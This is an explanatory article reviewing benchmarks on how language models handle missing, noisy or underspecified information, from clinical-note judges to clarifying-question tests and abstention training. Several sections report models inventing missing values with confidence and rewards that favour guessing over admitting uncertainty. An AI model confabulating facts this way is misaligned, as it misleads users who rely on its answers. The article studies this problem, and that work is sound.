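Outside a test like this, there is usually no complete copy to compare against. Some doctors use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and a model judge may then check the note against the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such judges notice omissions. It uses pairs of notes that differ by a single error. In 293 pairs the flawed note lacks a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contains an added or altered one.

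They tried eight versions of the judge. Half were told to check completeness as well as accuracy, half gave a score instead of a yes/no verdict, and half combined eight responses instead of using one. Depending on the version, the judge rated the flawed note below its correct twin in 79 to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63% of pairs with an omission. Ties count as half, so guessing would give 50%. Judges in Madiraju's experiment may have accepted solutions with a deleted step because they weren't asked to check completeness, but in this experiment asking the judge to do so helped only a little.

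Comparing two versions of a note, one with an omission and one without, is also easier than the actual task, in which the judge sees only one note. On single notes, the version that did best on pairs flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Markers can't help here, because anyone who knew where to put them would already have found the omission. What did help was replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with many specific ones:

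1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note.
2. A second check removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades the remaining facts by severity.
3. For each fact, a model decides whether the note contains it.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the correct notes. When a single prompt told the model to list the facts and then check them, and the model could reason at length, it flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively.

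The last step matters because a single omission is hard to detect from the share of listed facts that a note contains. The list has about 38 facts, so omitting one lowers that share by less than three percentage points. Correct notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On a held-out part of the test, flagging notes whose share fell below a threshold caught 7.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the correct notes. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same individual verdicts.

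When Fox and colleagues gave the list of facts to an ordinary judge that still returned one overall score, its success on pairs with an omission rose only from 57% to 63%. Requiring a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%.

Both methods still miss most omissions, and they do worst when the fact also appears elsewhere in the note. The four-step procedure caught none of 57 such cases, and the single prompt caught four. Some of these misses are less serious, since a doctor who reads the whole note will find the fact, though usually under a different heading. False-alarm rates rose on notes from commercial products, to 22% for the procedure and 44% for the single prompt. Some of those alarms may have been real omissions that the earlier human and model checks had missed. The four-step procedure detects only missing facts, so invented ones need a separate check.

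Unlike the models, physicians don't seem to find omissions harder to catch than factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison with the models is loose.

None of these rates can be interpreted without the false-alarm rate. In one experiment in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a frontier model reviewed lists of acceptable answers. It detected omitted answers 57% of the time, but it also reported omissions 84% of the time when there were none.

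### Plausible and correct restorations

Once a model has found a gap, it has to check whether the input determines what belongs there. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026), which tests models on faulty descriptions of planning and scheduling problems, counts a gap as recoverable only if the text entails exactly one repair. A usual convention doesn't make a gap recoverable unless the alternative would contradict the text or make the task incoherent.

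The sprint problem is flawed under this rule. If James runs three sprints per session, covering 180 metres in total, and has three sessions a week, his weekly total must be 540 metres. But the sprints could be 50, 60 and 70 metres long, so we can recover the length of each sprint only if we are also told that they are equal.

In some restoration tests, the original can be recovered from the altered input. A script can do this for Golikov and colleagues' scrambled problems, and *ReverseMath* keeps a problem with a hidden number only if the rest of the problem determines that number. A sentence removed from ordinary prose can rarely be recovered from the remaining text.

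In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) replaced one to three sentences with a placeholder in news articles, encyclopedia entries and short stories to make 9,142 items. They asked 20 open models to fill the gaps. GPT-4.1-mini rated each completion from 1 to 5 for fluency, faithfulness to the context, coherence with the text on both sides, consistency with the story, and informativeness. With moderately detailed instructions, the models averaged 3.80. The highest-scoring model was the small Gemma 2 2B, which scored 4.02 with a shorter instruction.

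None of these ratings measures whether the model restored the missing information. Suppose that in a story, Maria leaves home without an umbrella and arrives at work soaked. The missing sentence could be "It began to rain" or "A bus drove through a puddle beside her." Both deserve a good rating, but they describe different events, and a reader can't tell from the story which one happened.

Hossain and colleagues compared their ratings with five measures of similarity to the removed text, and the strongest correlation was only 0.141. Fewer than 0.15% of completions reproduced the removed text nearly word for word. The choice of measure can change which model looks better. With the same short instruction, Gemma 2 2B had a higher rating than Llama 3.3 70B (4.02 against 3.64), but Llama's completions were slightly closer to the removed text (0.375 against 0.342, averaged over the five measures).

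Similarity to the original text isn't a good measure of whether a model has recovered a fact. If the original says "Each sprint is 60 metres", then "Each sprint is 80 metres" is almost identical but wrong. A tester should instead ask for a specific omitted fact that the remaining text determines, and compare the answer with that fact.

Very low ratings were most common in stories of five or six sentences, where they reached 16% for some gap positions and lengths. They stayed below 2% in the longer texts listed. More context makes it easier to write something that fits, but the missing fact can be recovered only if the context contains the necessary clues.

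### Applying a stated default

Some inputs come with a rule for interpreting blanks. If James's training log records every run, no entry for Sunday means that he didn't run on Sunday, but if he sometimes forgets to fill it in, he may have run that day. The ordinary sprint problem also relies on such a rule, because 540 is correct only if the text includes all of James's running.

Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, tested whether models follow these rules when the prompt states them. They wrote 320 scenarios and presented each one under three rules for a fact that the record neither states nor implies:

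- **Open world:** the fact is unknown.
- **Closed world:** the fact is false.
- **Locally closed world:** the fact is false if it belongs to a category that the prompt lists as complete, and unknown otherwise.

In one scenario, a software service may go into production if it has passed its tests and has approval. Service F has passed its unit tests, but the record contains nothing about approval. The answer to whether Service F may go into production is "unknown" in the open world and "false" in the closed world. In the locally closed world, it is "false" only if the prompt lists permission to go into production as a complete category.

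Stating only that the list of approvals is complete wouldn't make "false" the correct answer under the benchmark's definition, because the rule gives one way to obtain permission without saying that it is the only way. Many people would read it as the only way, so answering "false" would be a fairly natural mistake for a model.

The answer changes with the rule in 192 of the scenarios, while in the other 128 the record determines it under every rule. The table gives overall accuracy, then the percentage of the 192 scenarios in which a model got all three versions right. The last two columns split accuracy in the locally closed world by whether the relevant category was complete.

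| Model | Overall | All three right | Category complete | Category not complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 52.4 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 49.7 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a program can score 70% while ignoring the rule. If it treats every absent fact as unknown, it gets all 384 versions of the fixed scenarios right, along with 192 open-world versions and 96 locally closed ones, or 672 out of 960. But it never gets all three versions of a changing scenario right. (The paper also reports a baseline with 90% overall and none of the changing scenarios fully right. That is impossible, since getting two versions right in each of them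 would give only 80%.)

Mistral Medium often answered "unknown" when the prompt had declared the relevant category complete, and this error accounted for almost all of its failures. Llama 4 Maverick, an older model than DeepSeek V4 Pro, made hardly any mistakes, which suggests that the instructions were clear enough to follow.

The same error affects decisions. When the models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, five of the six asked for more information in 21 to 46% of the cases where the record already called for a denial. Another test gave the models one complete source and one partial source. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly treated absence from the partial source as a "no" in 30% of the relevant cases. Mistral Medium never made that mistake, but it failed to treat absence from the complete source as a "no" in 29%.

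A third test changed the rule during a conversation. The prompt first declared everything complete, then shortened the list of complete categories. When the shorter list still covered the question, the correct answer was still "false", but Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" 97% of the time, compared with 4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

All of these scenarios use formulaic sentences and state the rule outright. Belardinelli and colleagues accept that the results concern following such rules, not reasoning in general. Many real records include no statement of whether they are complete, so the model first has to work out which rule applies.

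### Separating inference from confabulation

A paired test gives the model two nearly identical problems, but only one contains the clue needed to fill the gap. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes these pairs by deleting one example from each solvable language puzzle. For the sprint problem, the shared text could be "James runs 3 equal sprints per session and has 3 sessions a week", followed by one of the additions below. The model must then give both the length of a sprint and the weekly distance.

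| Version | Addition | Sprint | Week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | He runs 171 metres per session. | 57 metres | 513 metres |
| Unrecoverable | He rests for 171 seconds per session. | Not determined | 9d metres, where d is the sprint length |
| Default needed | He rests for 171 seconds per session. If a sprint length is neither stated nor possible to work out, use 80 metres. | 80 metres | 720 metres |
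| Default not needed | He runs 171 metres per session. If a sprint length is neither stated nor possible to work out, use 80 metres. | 57 metres | 513 metres |

The recoverable and unrecoverable versions contain the same numbers and differ by only a few words, so the model can't tell them apart by counting the numbers. Each version needs its own conversation, or the model could carry the answer from one to the next.

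Suppose a tester writes 100 such pairs with different numbers and gets these results:

| Recoverable version | Unrecoverable version | Pairs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct length | Notes the gap | 50 | Infers the length when it can and notices when it can't |
| Correct length | Invents a length | 30 | Can infer, but confabulates without the clue |
| Wrong length | Invents a length | 8 | Guesses both times, or makes an arithmetic error in the recoverable version |
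| Declines | Notes the gap | 12 | Treats every unstated length as missing |

A tester who used only the recoverable problems would report 80% accuracy and miss the 30 pairs in which the model also supplies a length when none can be recovered. Using only the unrecoverable problems would give an abstention rate of 62%, which includes 12 pairs in which the model also declines the recoverable version. The model handles both versions correctly in 50 pairs.

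When the model does invent a length, asking it several times can help show where the length came from. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) sorts models' answers to questions whose context the researchers removed. Of 400 cases, 13.5% were "memorized", meaning the model kept giving the right answer without the context. In 10.2% it kept giving the same wrong answer, and in 43.8% its answers varied. The rest fitted none of these patterns. A model that gives 60 metres every time for the published sprint problem may remember the original. One that always gives 100 metres is probably using a familiar distance, and one whose answers vary is guessing.

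The tester should also repeat the pairs with an instruction to use only the information provided. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave models reference material that covered only some parts of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim in 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B in 90%. Adding one sentence cut these rates to 0% and 6%, although Llama then withheld an answer on 7% of the covered parts. If the invented sprint lengths also disappear, the model can recognise the gap but fills it unless told not to.

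The two versions with a default reveal different mistakes. A model that declines to answer when the default is needed has ignored the rule, as most models in *ClosureBench* often did. A model that answers 80 metres when the session total is available has applied the rule before checking whether it could work out the length.

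## Testing whether a model asks for what it needs

If an input omits a value and gives no clue or default for it, a model can still get the value by asking. To grade the model's questions, a tester needs to know in advance which replies would determine the answer.

### Which facts would settle the answer

*QuestBench*, by Li and colleagues, treats each task as a constraint satisfaction problem, a standard form in computer science, and covers problems that lack a single fact. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, extend the method to several missing facts in a benchmark called MT-InfoSeek. (They are a different team from the one that wrote *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*.)

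Such a problem has five parts. For the sprint problem without its sprint length, they are:

- the variables: sprints per session (s), sessions per week (n), sprint length (d), distance per session (m) and weekly distance (w);
- the values each variable may take, here the positive numbers;
- the constraints: m = s × d and w = m × n;
- the known values: s = 3 and n = 3;
- the target, w.

Let Ω be the set of all complete assignments of values that satisfy the constraints and agree with the known values. The target is known if every assignment in Ω gives it the same value. Here w could still be 450 or 900, for example, so it is unknown.

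A set of unknown variables is sufficient if learning their values would make the target known, whatever those values are. A minimal sufficient set is a sufficient set of the smallest size, and that size, k, measures how much is missing. The target itself doesn't count, so a model can't just ask how far James runs in a week. In the sprint problem, k is 1 and there are two minimal sufficient sets, {d} and {m}. A tester who accepts only a question about the sprint length would wrongly mark down a model that asks for the distance per session.

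MT-InfoSeek gives the example of a guessing game. The player knows that the hidden animal can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The player may ask whether it has gills, lays eggs or has feathers.

| Animal | Gills | Lays eggs | Feathers | Answers that identify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Yes | Some species | No | Gills |
| Penguin | No | Yes | Yes | Feathers |
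| Dolphin | No | No | No | Gills and eggs |
| Turtle | No | Yes | No | All three |

No two of these questions separate all four animals. Without the question about gills, a player couldn't tell the turtle from an egg-laying shark. Without the one about eggs, the turtle could be a dolphin, and without the one about feathers, a penguin. So k is 3, though a player who asks about gills first and hears "yes" can stop there. Huang and colleagues write that the penguin takes all three questions, which seems to be a mistake, because only the penguin has feathers and so the question about feathers is enough to identify it.

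The value of k also depends on which questions the rules allow. The two questions "Is it warm-blooded?" and "Does it lay eggs on land?" would separate the four animals.

### Choosing one question

In *QuestBench*, the model picks a question from a list. The logic problems give if-then rules and some facts about a person called Alice, then ask whether she has some other property. In the planning problems, the positions of some toy blocks are uncertain, and the model needs the shortest series of moves to a goal. The other two types of problem are school mathematics, one written as equations and the other in words. The table shows the percentage of the time that each of four models picked a correct question without worked examples.

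| Model | Logic | Planning | Equations | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 96.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 96.7 | 86.8 |

The mathematics problems had only 3.5 variables on average, against 38 for logic and 46 for planning, so the models had much less to choose from. The models are also old, from 2024 and early 2025. Still, a conventional search program searching ten steps deep found a correct question for 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems.

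Li and colleagues then checked whether the models failed only because the problems were too hard. They kept only the problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact. Gemini's planning score rose from 47.3% to 53.8%, and its logic score stayed at 37.4%. They conclude that being able to solve a problem may be necessary for asking the right question about it, but isn't sufficient.

For logic problems, a model can often pass that check by guessing. A problem stayed in if the model solved at least one of its complete versions, and a problem could have several, each with a yes/no answer. Random guesses on five versions would get at least one right 97% of the time. Gemma 2 2B picked a correct question for only 0.1% of the logic problems but passed the check on 96% of them.

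MT-InfoSeek provides better evidence for the same conclusion. Qwen3.5-27B solved all of MT-InfoSeek's logic problems when given the missing facts. It named the right fact 47% of the time when told that exactly one was missing, and the right pair 20.5% of the time when told that two were missing. One likely reason is that solving a logic problem means applying rules to known facts, while choosing a question means working back from the target to find which unknown fact would decide it.

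### Several missing facts

MT-InfoSeek has 5,251 problems in five domains: logic, mathematics, gene regulation, medicine and the game of Twenty Questions. They produce 9,006 tasks, because many problems come in several versions with the same opening information and different hidden answers. A model that always guesses the likeliest answer therefore gets some versions wrong. (The mathematics problems have only one version each, but a number is hard to guess.)

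Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B on MediQ, an earlier benchmark in which a model can question a patient before choosing from a list of answers. When they gave it only the opening information and didn't let it ask anything, it chose correctly 58 to 69% of the time on three sets of questions, compared with 86 to 91% when it had all the information. A model could therefore get a respectable score on MediQ without asking any useful questions.

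In one test, models had to say how many more facts they needed to solve a logic problem, from 0 to 4, or reply that they weren't sure. They called only 0.6% of the underspecified problems complete. With two facts missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. GPT-5 got the number right 93.5% of the time with one missing fact, 50% with two and 25.5% with three.

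The 0.6% is less impressive than it sounds, because the reported results cover only problems with one, two or three missing facts. A model that labelled every problem underspecified would have scored a perfect 0%. *QuestBench* mixed complete and underspecified logic problems, and the best F1 score for identifying the underspecified ones was 62, compared with 42 for random labelling. The models it tested were older, so the two results can't show whether newer ones are less likely to label complete problems underspecified.

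In another test, models had to name the missing facts in advance, without knowing how many there were. When two facts were missing, no model named exactly the right set more than 40% of the time, and when three were missing, none did so more than 20% of the time. The instructions probably contributed to this, because models could ask up to four questions and were told to choose the combination that provides the most information, which encourages asking for more than the minimum. When one fact was missing, GPT-5 included it 64.5% of the time but named it alone only 31% of the time. When told that exactly one was missing, it named the right one 58.5% of the time.

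### Whether the model learned enough

In the main test, the model asks one question per turn, for up to 10 turns, and decides when to answer. For the logic and gene problems, a program replies truthfully but picks the least helpful reply when it has a choice, which makes the test harsher than talking to a cooperative user.

The main measure is **final sufficiency**, the share of conversations in which the model had learned enough to determine the target by the time it answered, whether or not its answer was right. The table shows the results for logic in per cent, except for the last column, which gives the average number of questions.

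| Model | Enough facts, 1 missing | Enough facts, 2 missing | Enough facts, 3 missing | Right answer, 3 missing | Questions, 3 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 4.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 97.8 | 94.0 | 90.3 | 95.3 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 93.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.5 | 79.5 | 71.3 | 84.3 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5 | 60.3 | 40.5 | 67.5 | 2.8 |
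| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3 | 61.0 | 38.0 | 69.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 71.0 | 49.0 | 27.5 | 61.8 | 3.7 |

Every model answered correctly more often than it had enough information to do so, because the answer is either true or false and a guess can be right by chance. If a model guesses at random whenever it lacks the facts, its accuracy should equal its final sufficiency plus half of the remainder. For Qwen3-30B with three facts missing, that gives 27.5 + 72.5/2 = 63.8%, close to the actual 61.8%. Its accuracy alone does not show that it had enough information in only about a quarter of the conversations.

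The lower-scoring models often stopped too early. Gemini 3 Flash asked 2.8 questions on average when as many as three facts were missing, so one unhelpful question could leave it without a fact it needed. To test whether stopping early was the problem, Huang and colleagues rejected any answer that came before the third question. Qwen3-30B's final sufficiency rose from 27.5% to 53.2%, while GPT-5-mini's hardly changed. The gain isn't only from extra questions, because, as they acknowledge, the model can also infer from a rejection that it doesn't yet know enough.

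An unhelpful first question did little harm if the second was good. For 12 of 14 models, final sufficiency in these conversations was within five points of its level in conversations that began with a good question.

The ranking of models changes with the subject. The gene problems give rules for how genes switch one another on and off, and the model has to find the stable state the network reaches. With four values missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro gathered enough information 90.6% of the time, compared with 62.8% for GPT-5 and 10.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran under fewer conditions than the others, but its 38% on logic doesn't mean it is bad at asking questions in general.

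### Asking in the right order

MT-InfoSeek's medical problems come from 59 diagnostic flowcharts, in which each finding determines what to check next. The model gets a list of permitted questions, some of them irrelevant. When three findings were missing, GPT-5-mini obtained all three in about a third of cases. In those cases, it gave the right recommendation 82% of the time if it had followed the flowchart's order and 62% of the time if it hadn't.

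Huang and colleagues infer that asking in the wrong order lowers accuracy. But medical knowledge could explain much of the gap in accuracy, because a model that knows the flowchart will tend both to ask in the right order and to know what the findings mean. When the researchers supplied all the flowcharts, GPT-5-mini's overall accuracy on these cases rose from 56% to 88%. In cases where it then obtained all three findings, it scored 98% when it had asked in the right order and 93% when it had not, although there were only 15 wrong-order cases. A test of order itself would have to give the same model the same findings in different orders.

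### Why models ask here and not elsewhere

GPT-5 gathered enough facts in 95.5% of MT-InfoSeek's hardest logic problems but scored 20 out of 100 on Tong and colleagues' five-category scale. The two tests differ in both material and instructions. MT-InfoSeek's logic prompt includes a warning in capitals that the initial facts are insufficient and that the model must ask questions before answering, while an ordinary request for James's weekly distance has no such warning.

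Removing the warning lowered Qwen3-4B's final sufficiency on the logic problems by 14 points and Qwen3-30B's on the gene problems by about the same amount. It made no measurable difference to GPT-5-mini. But even the shortened prompt explains how to ask a question and tells the model to decide whether it has enough information, so the experiment doesn't show what GPT-5-mini would do with an ordinary request.

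Allowing a model to ask questions does not always make it ask, either. MT-InfoSeek's mathematics prompt allows questions but contains no warning. When one value was missing, Qwen3-30B obtained it in 98.5% of the simpler problems. In a harder set with longer chains of equations, it asked an average of only 0.46 questions per problem, so it must have answered more than half of them without asking. In *QuestBench*, GPT-4o replied "not sure" to 0.7% of planning problems when the prompt offered that option, although 41.8% of the planning problems were underspecified.

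### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often leave something out of their first message and add it later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, imitated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One example begins "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

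A model that answers before the last message will probably say three hours. But eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The model then has to abandon an answer that was reasonable when it gave it.

The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. The models weren't told that more information was coming. Average performance fell from 90% with the complete instruction to 65% when it came in pieces. A fall from 90 to 65 is a 28% drop, but the abstract gives the average drop as 39% and a figure caption gives it as 35%, so the exact size is unclear. Scores fell even in conversations of only two turns.

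Laban and colleagues split the drop in performance into a small decline in aptitude (how well a model does in its best runs) and a large increase in unreliability (the gap between its best and worst runs). The models tended to make assumptions about missing details, propose a full solution too soon and then stick to it.

Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, which could itself lower scores. As a control, the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. If a model succeeds with the original and the list but fails in the conversation, the problem is the delay between pieces rather than the rewording.

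This experiment tests whether a model can wait for information and revise its earlier answers. It doesn't measure whether the model can find out what it needs, because the simulated user supplies the next piece whether or not the model asks. Laban and colleagues argue that real conversations would probably go worse, since their simulated user always provides everything in the end. But real users can also help in ways the simulated user can't, such as by saying at the start that they will send the details in a moment.

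### Agents with incomplete instructions

A manual or recorded demonstration that an agent works from may omit a step or include one that no longer applies. In *Beyond Blind Following*, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) introduced the MIRAGE benchmark to test how agents handle such flawed guidance. It generates navigation, cooking and game environments and varies how accurate and relevant the guidance is. It also includes realistic web tasks with noisy or underspecified instructions taken from demonstrations. The researchers report critical failures in current agents.

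Unlike the models in MT-InfoSeek, agents can also look for the missing fact themselves. If a user asks a coding agent to "use the normal date format", the existing code may show which format that is, and asking would then waste the user's time. But if half the files use one format and half use another, the agent should ask. A test of agents should therefore record whether each missing fact is available in the environment. If it is, the agent should look it up, much as a model should fill a recoverable gap in a word problem by inference.

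A wrong guess can also do more harm when the model is an agent. In a chat, the user can correct the wrong answer, but an agent may already have deleted a file or sent a payment.

### The cost of needless questions

In MT-InfoSeek, the models that gathered enough facts also asked more questions than they needed to. When a logic problem was missing one fact, GPT-5 asked 2.1 questions on average and kept asking after it had enough information in 58.5% of the conversations, a share that rose to 81.5% when three facts were missing.

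The extra questions may still be worth it. With three facts missing, GPT-5 asked 1.9 more questions than Gemini 3 Flash and gave the right answer 29.8 percentage points more often. Dividing 1.9 by 0.298 gives about 6.4, so GPT-5's behaviour is preferable if a wrong answer costs the user more than answering six or seven questions. That is surely true of a drug dose and probably false of a restaurant suggestion. (The comparison is between two different models, so it doesn't show that Gemini would gain as much from asking more.)

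MT-InfoSeek treats all questions as equally burdensome, a simplification that Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Their flowchart for pelvic pain includes the duration of the pain, which a patient can report in a few seconds, a pregnancy test, and a laparoscopy, which is keyhole surgery to look inside the abdomen. A model that asked about everything would get a high final sufficiency score, even though it would be requesting surgery for patients who don't need it.

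Testers should set a penalty for each question if some are much more burdensome than others, and should include complete problems, which need no questions. Otherwise, a model scores best by asking questions until it reaches the turn limit.

### A protocol for testers

The following procedure separates failing to ask from failing to use the replies.

1. Write each problem as a list of facts and constraints, and use a program to find every minimal sufficient set. Make several versions with different hidden values, so that a conventional guess is usually wrong. Add complete problems of the same kind.
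2. Fix the simulated user's facts before the conversation starts. The user gives a fact when the model asks for it, says "I don't know" to any other question, and volunteers nothing.
3. Set a turn limit, such as ten, without telling the model, because a stated limit can change when it stops. Count the conversations that reach the limit separately.
4. Run every incomplete problem in separate conversations with an ordinary request, with permission to ask, and with an instruction to answer immediately. The last of these measures guessing.
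5. As a control, give the model all the facts in its first message.
6. Record final sufficiency, accuracy, the number of questions, and how many of them came after the model already had enough information.

A program can play the user if the model chooses its questions from a list. If the model writes its own questions, another model usually has to match them to the facts, and the tester should check a sample of the matches by hand. For MT-InfoSeek's medical problems, an audit of 200 replies found that 7% were clear mismatches. In one, the model asked about the type of hair loss, but the simulated user treated this as a question about how long the hair loss had lasted.

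A second simulated user is also worth trying, because it can show whether the score depends on which model plays the user. In Twenty Questions, GPT-5 identified 54% of 111 common things when GPT-5-mini answered its questions, but only 40% when a Qwen model did. The Qwen model's answers may have been less accurate, or the difference may partly be chance.

Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 problems when given all the facts. When two facts are missing from each problem and the model may ask for them, it gathers enough information for 60 problems and solves 57 of those. It also gets 8 of the other 40 right, which matches its 20% success rate when told to answer immediately. Its accuracy falls to 65%, and the whole 30-point loss comes from conversations in which it stopped asking too soon or asked the wrong questions. If it had gathered enough information for 95 problems and still solved only 65,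 better questions would hardly help, and the tester should look at how it uses facts that arrive late in a conversation.

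## Training and prompting for robustness, and how to check the gain

Many of the models in these tests invented a missing value when they could have asked for it or declined to answer. A common explanation is that developers train and rank models by how many final answers they get right. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly. If a correct answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, guessing averages 0.2 points, which is always better than the 0 points for abstaining. If each wrong answer instead loses p points, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8p, which is worse than abstaining when p exceeds 0.25.

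*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) credits this explanation to Kalai and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which attributes hallucination to rewards that favour guessing over abstention. It also cites *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025), which found that models trained by reinforcement learning may invent missing conditions and then answer with high confidence.

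The arithmetic applies most directly to hard problems that have an answer. Explaining why a model invents a sprint length requires a further assumption. If every training problem is complete, training never rewards the model for declining to answer, and the model may carry the habit of always answering over to problems that have no answer.

### Testing the explanation

Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on complete problems only, rewarding correct final answers. Both models had already been through supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) on the researchers' own synthetic data. On the team's Missing-Premise Benchmark, which uses the five-category scale from 0 to 100, Qwen3-8B fell from 22.81 to 8.66 and Qwen3-14B from 29.20 to 5.29. The drop shows that answer-only training can undo a recently taught behaviour, but not how it affects models without that earlier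 fine-tuning.

Llama 3.1 8B started without that preparation, and its score rose from 3.28 to 6.18. This isn't a good test either, because the training doesn't seem to have worked well. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 46.8% to 43.2%.

Liang and colleagues' results fit the explanation better. The original Qwen2.5 3B declined 18.8% of answerable problems and 9.4% of unanswerable ones. A version trained without any unanswerable problems learned to answer nearly everything. It declined 0.5% of answerable problems and 4.4% of unanswerable ones, while its accuracy on answerable problems rose from 48.8% to 67.5%. The effect on unanswerable problems was small, though, because the original model rarely declined those.

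Answer-only training changed what Qwen3-8B did by default, but such training doesn't seem to remove the ability to decline. When allowed to reply "I don't know", the answer-only model did slightly better on UMWP than the model it started from (74.11 against 72.57). It also scored higher on SUM, the problem set from the hallucination-tax study (52.11 against 45.77).

### Cleaning the input before solving

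The usual remedy for surface noise and distractors is to have the model clean up the problem before solving it. An early version, *R$^3$ Prompting* (2023), has the model pick out the key sentences, rephrase them, and then solve what is left. The prompt's worked examples include irrelevant sentences, some on the topic of the problem ("Josh had 7 marbles in his collection") and some off it ("Josh's father works 8 hours a day").

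Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, automated the prompt writing. They showed a language model pairs of damaged and original questions and had it write an instruction for correcting the damaged ones. The solver follows this instruction to correct each question, then follows a second automatically written instruction to solve it. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over six sets of arithmetic problems. With an ordinary prompt, accuracy on the undamaged problems was 84.3%.

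| Damage | Ordinary prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt | Correct, then solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or shuffled letters | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Words out of order | 78.4 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| Words that sound alike | 72.2 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Irrelevant statements | 58.9 | 58.4 | 74.0 |

In the first four rows, a chain-of-thought prompt alone accounts for more than half of the improvement. Correction matters much more for irrelevant statements, where the chain-of-thought prompt didn't help at all. The 84.3% is a poor measure of how much accuracy could still be recovered, because it comes from the ordinary prompt. On one of the six sets, chain-of-thought prompting scored 96.3% on text with damaged letters, while the ordinary prompt scored 90.5% on clean text.

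Mu and colleagues built the correction instruction from examples of the same five kinds of damage they tested. Their results therefore don't show how well the instruction would work on other kinds that a user's message may contain, such as a table pasted without its column breaks.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways to get models to refine the noisy problems in *GSM-Noise* before solving them. Prompting improved performance by 2 to 12%, supervised fine-tuning by 4 to 13%, and reinforcement learning by 3 to 25%. Reinforcement learning produced the largest gain, but the ranges overlap so much that a developer can't assume it will beat a good prompt on a particular model.

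*Lost in the Noise* trains models in a related skill with a reward called RARE, which a model earns by identifying the helpful information in a noisy context. The paper reports better results on both clean and noisy inputs.

Cleaning can also remove information needed for the correct answer. A cleaner that deletes the mention of the eggs Janet uses in her hair mask changes the correct answer from $14 to $18. It may also remove a contradiction or fill in a missing number with a plausible one, and the solver then cannot detect that the original problem was defective. Testers should therefore run the cleaning step on contradictory and underspecified problems as well as noisy ones.

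### Grading the response to a gap

Cleaning the input cannot supply a missing premise, so training has to reward a different response. The simplest method mixes answerable and unanswerable problems and rewards the model for solving the answerable ones and replying "I don't know" to the rest.

Tong and colleagues' method, Ask-Condition-Abstain training, replaces that single reward with five reward levels. About 30% of the training problems lack a premise. For each of these, a GPT-based judge sorts the model's response into one of five categories, with rewards ranging from 1.0 for asking about the missing premise to −1.0 for inventing one without saying so.

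Qwen3-8B scored 51.73 on the Missing-Premise Benchmark, compared with 48.72 for a version trained to say "I don't know". The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 57.20 against 49.43, and Llama 53.56 against 51.29. These are large improvements on answer-only training. But a model that declined every problem without explanation would score 50, so most of Qwen3-8B's gain from 8.66 to 51.73 could come from plain refusals. Changing 33 of its 274 responses from abstentions to conditional answers would add as much as its three-point advantage over "I don't know" training.

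Tong and colleagues report that abstention appeared early in training, while conditional answers and questions gradually became more common. This pattern fits the scores. Abstaining is easier to learn than identifying the missing fact and working out how the answer depends on it.

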